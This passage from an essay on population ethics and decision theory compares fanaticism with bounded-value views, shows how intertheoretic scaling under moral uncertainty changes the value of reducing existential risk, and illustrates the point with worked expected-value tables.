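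Sandberg and Manheim would avoid fanaticism by ignoring extremely small probabilities. But almost any outcome becomes extremely improbable if we describe it in enough detail. For example, a 50 per cent chance of ten happy years consists of countless ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by giving almost no weight to the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, but the exact cut-off then matters too much. On this approach, creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

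Fanaticism may be no easier to accept. It implies that some gambles, similar to the St Petersburg game, are better than every prize they can pay, so whatever the player wins, they would rather give it back and play again. It also implies that, if infinite value is possible, any chance of getting it is better than any finite utopia. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but still spend nearly everything on looking for it. They add that this might make little difference to what we should do today, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes would have the best chance of finding infinite value. But the main reason to prevent a disaster would then be the remote chance of infinite value, not the suffering the disaster would cause.

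Philosophers disagree about which drawback is worse. According to a summary by the Global Priorities Institute, Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism partly because anyone who rejects it must let the size of the prizes change how they compare gambles. They might prefer a long shot to a sure thing when both prizes are small, but reverse that preference when both are a billion times larger. The institute also summarises a middle position from Tarsney, in which people have incomplete preferences and so need not be fanatical or anti-fanatical.

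### Why reducing existential risk need not be a long shot

The argument for reducing existential risk is fanatical only if it relies on tiny probabilities. Suppose governments could together cut this century's risk from 10 to 9 per cent. They would have a one-in-100 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people take precautions against much smaller risks every day. Even if only one surviving civilisation in ten had a long and excellent future, the chance of securing such a future would be one in 1,000. With H at 1,000, that chance is worth about one present-world century, so even someone with a bounded view should be willing to give up a great deal for it.

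The chances look much smaller to a single donor. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 million on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100 million. But if returns didn't diminish, 10,000 such donations would lower it by one in 10,000. Someone who ignores every probability below one in a million would tell each donor to keep the money, yet tell a government to fund the whole $10 billion programme. It makes more sense to judge the donations as parts of the programme.

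This defence doesn't help when the enormous value is improbable. In Tarsney's model, a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10^25 minds could determine whether reducing risk is better than public health. More donors would raise the chance of survival, but not the chance that stars support that many minds. The defence also fails if nobody can change the risk by more than a minute amount, and judging that requires evidence about particular projects.

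### How to act when unsure whether value has a limit

We still need a way to choose between gambles without knowing whether value has a limit. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's earlier example, the safer option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The bolder option has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The table shows each option's value on each of their three views, with the best feasible future at 1, extinction at 0 and dystopia treated as the worst feasible future.

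| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future | Safer option | Bolder option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit only on good | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

If both good and bad have limits, for example, the safer option is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, and the bolder option is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.60. The bolder option is better only if value has no limits, and it is disastrous if only good has a limit.

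The numbers are comparable only within a row, since each row has its own arbitrary unit. The average of a column therefore depends on the units chosen. Multiplying every value in one row by 1,000 would give that view 1,000 times as much influence on the average without changing which choices are best on that view. Setting the best future at 1 in every row assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. Other assumptions are possible, and the table shows what some of them imply.

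| What all three views are assumed to agree on | Safer option | Bolder option |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The difference between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The difference between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whatever each pair of views seems to share | 167 | 1,667 |

The last row follows Moorhouse and MacAskill's pairwise method. The view with no limits and the view with a limit only on good both treat twice as much suffering as twice as bad, so it is natural to value the worst future at −10,000 on both. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the view with no limits. The two views that limit good place that limit where they do for the same reasons, so the best future stays at 1 on both. On this scale, the view with no limits has by far the most at stake, and the bolder option is ten times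 as good as the safer one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the first method's results depend on the size of the accessible universe. This objection also applies to the methods in the two middle rows.

Another method matches the views by variance, which measures how widely the value of possible futures varies on each view. This is meant to ensure that no view generally has more at stake than another. With the assumptions Moorhouse and MacAskill chose, the safer option comes out only slightly better than the other. But the result depends heavily on how likely the extreme futures are.

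Suppose we start by giving the best and worst futures a 1 per cent chance each and split the rest equally between extinction and common-sense utopia. The bolder option is then about twice as good as the safer one. But if we cut the starting chance of the worst future to 0.01 per cent, the bolder option becomes worse than extinction. On the view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad, nearly all the variance comes from the worst future, so making that future less likely gives the view much more influence.

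The choice of scale can determine whether survival is good. Suppose survivors have a 10 per cent chance of the best future, a 0.1 per cent chance of the worst and otherwise reach common-sense utopia. If we scale the views so that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on each, the average value of survival is −2.8, so preventing extinction does harm. With the pairwise method, the average is +328. It is also positive on the scales in the two middle rows of the table.

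Forethought describes a simpler method, matching the views on a small, familiar difference, such as one more stubbed toe in the actual world. Suppose we match a linear view and a view with H at 1,000 so that one present-world century has the same value on both. The best feasible future is then worth 10^22 on the linear view and 1,000 on the other. Someone who gave the linear view a probability of only one in a billion would still get an average above 10^13, almost all of it from the linear view.

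Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result that doesn't depend on how the scales are matched. They assume that a person ranks gambles by expected utility, even when unsure which theory of value is true. They also assume that the person prefers one option to another if it is at least as good on every theory the person takes seriously and better on at least one. It follows that the person's own values must be a weighted sum of the theories' values, with every weight positive. If value is unbounded on even one of these theories, the sum is unbounded too, so the person has to be fanatical, however little they believe that theory.

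Beckstead and Thomas think this could reasonably count against using expected utility for moral uncertainty at all. One alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely, but then a small change in belief can greatly change how someone acts. Someone with 51 per cent confidence in a limit of 10 and 49 per cent in the linear view would act as if the linear view were certainly false, but a shift of two percentage points towards the linear view would make them act as if it were certainly true.
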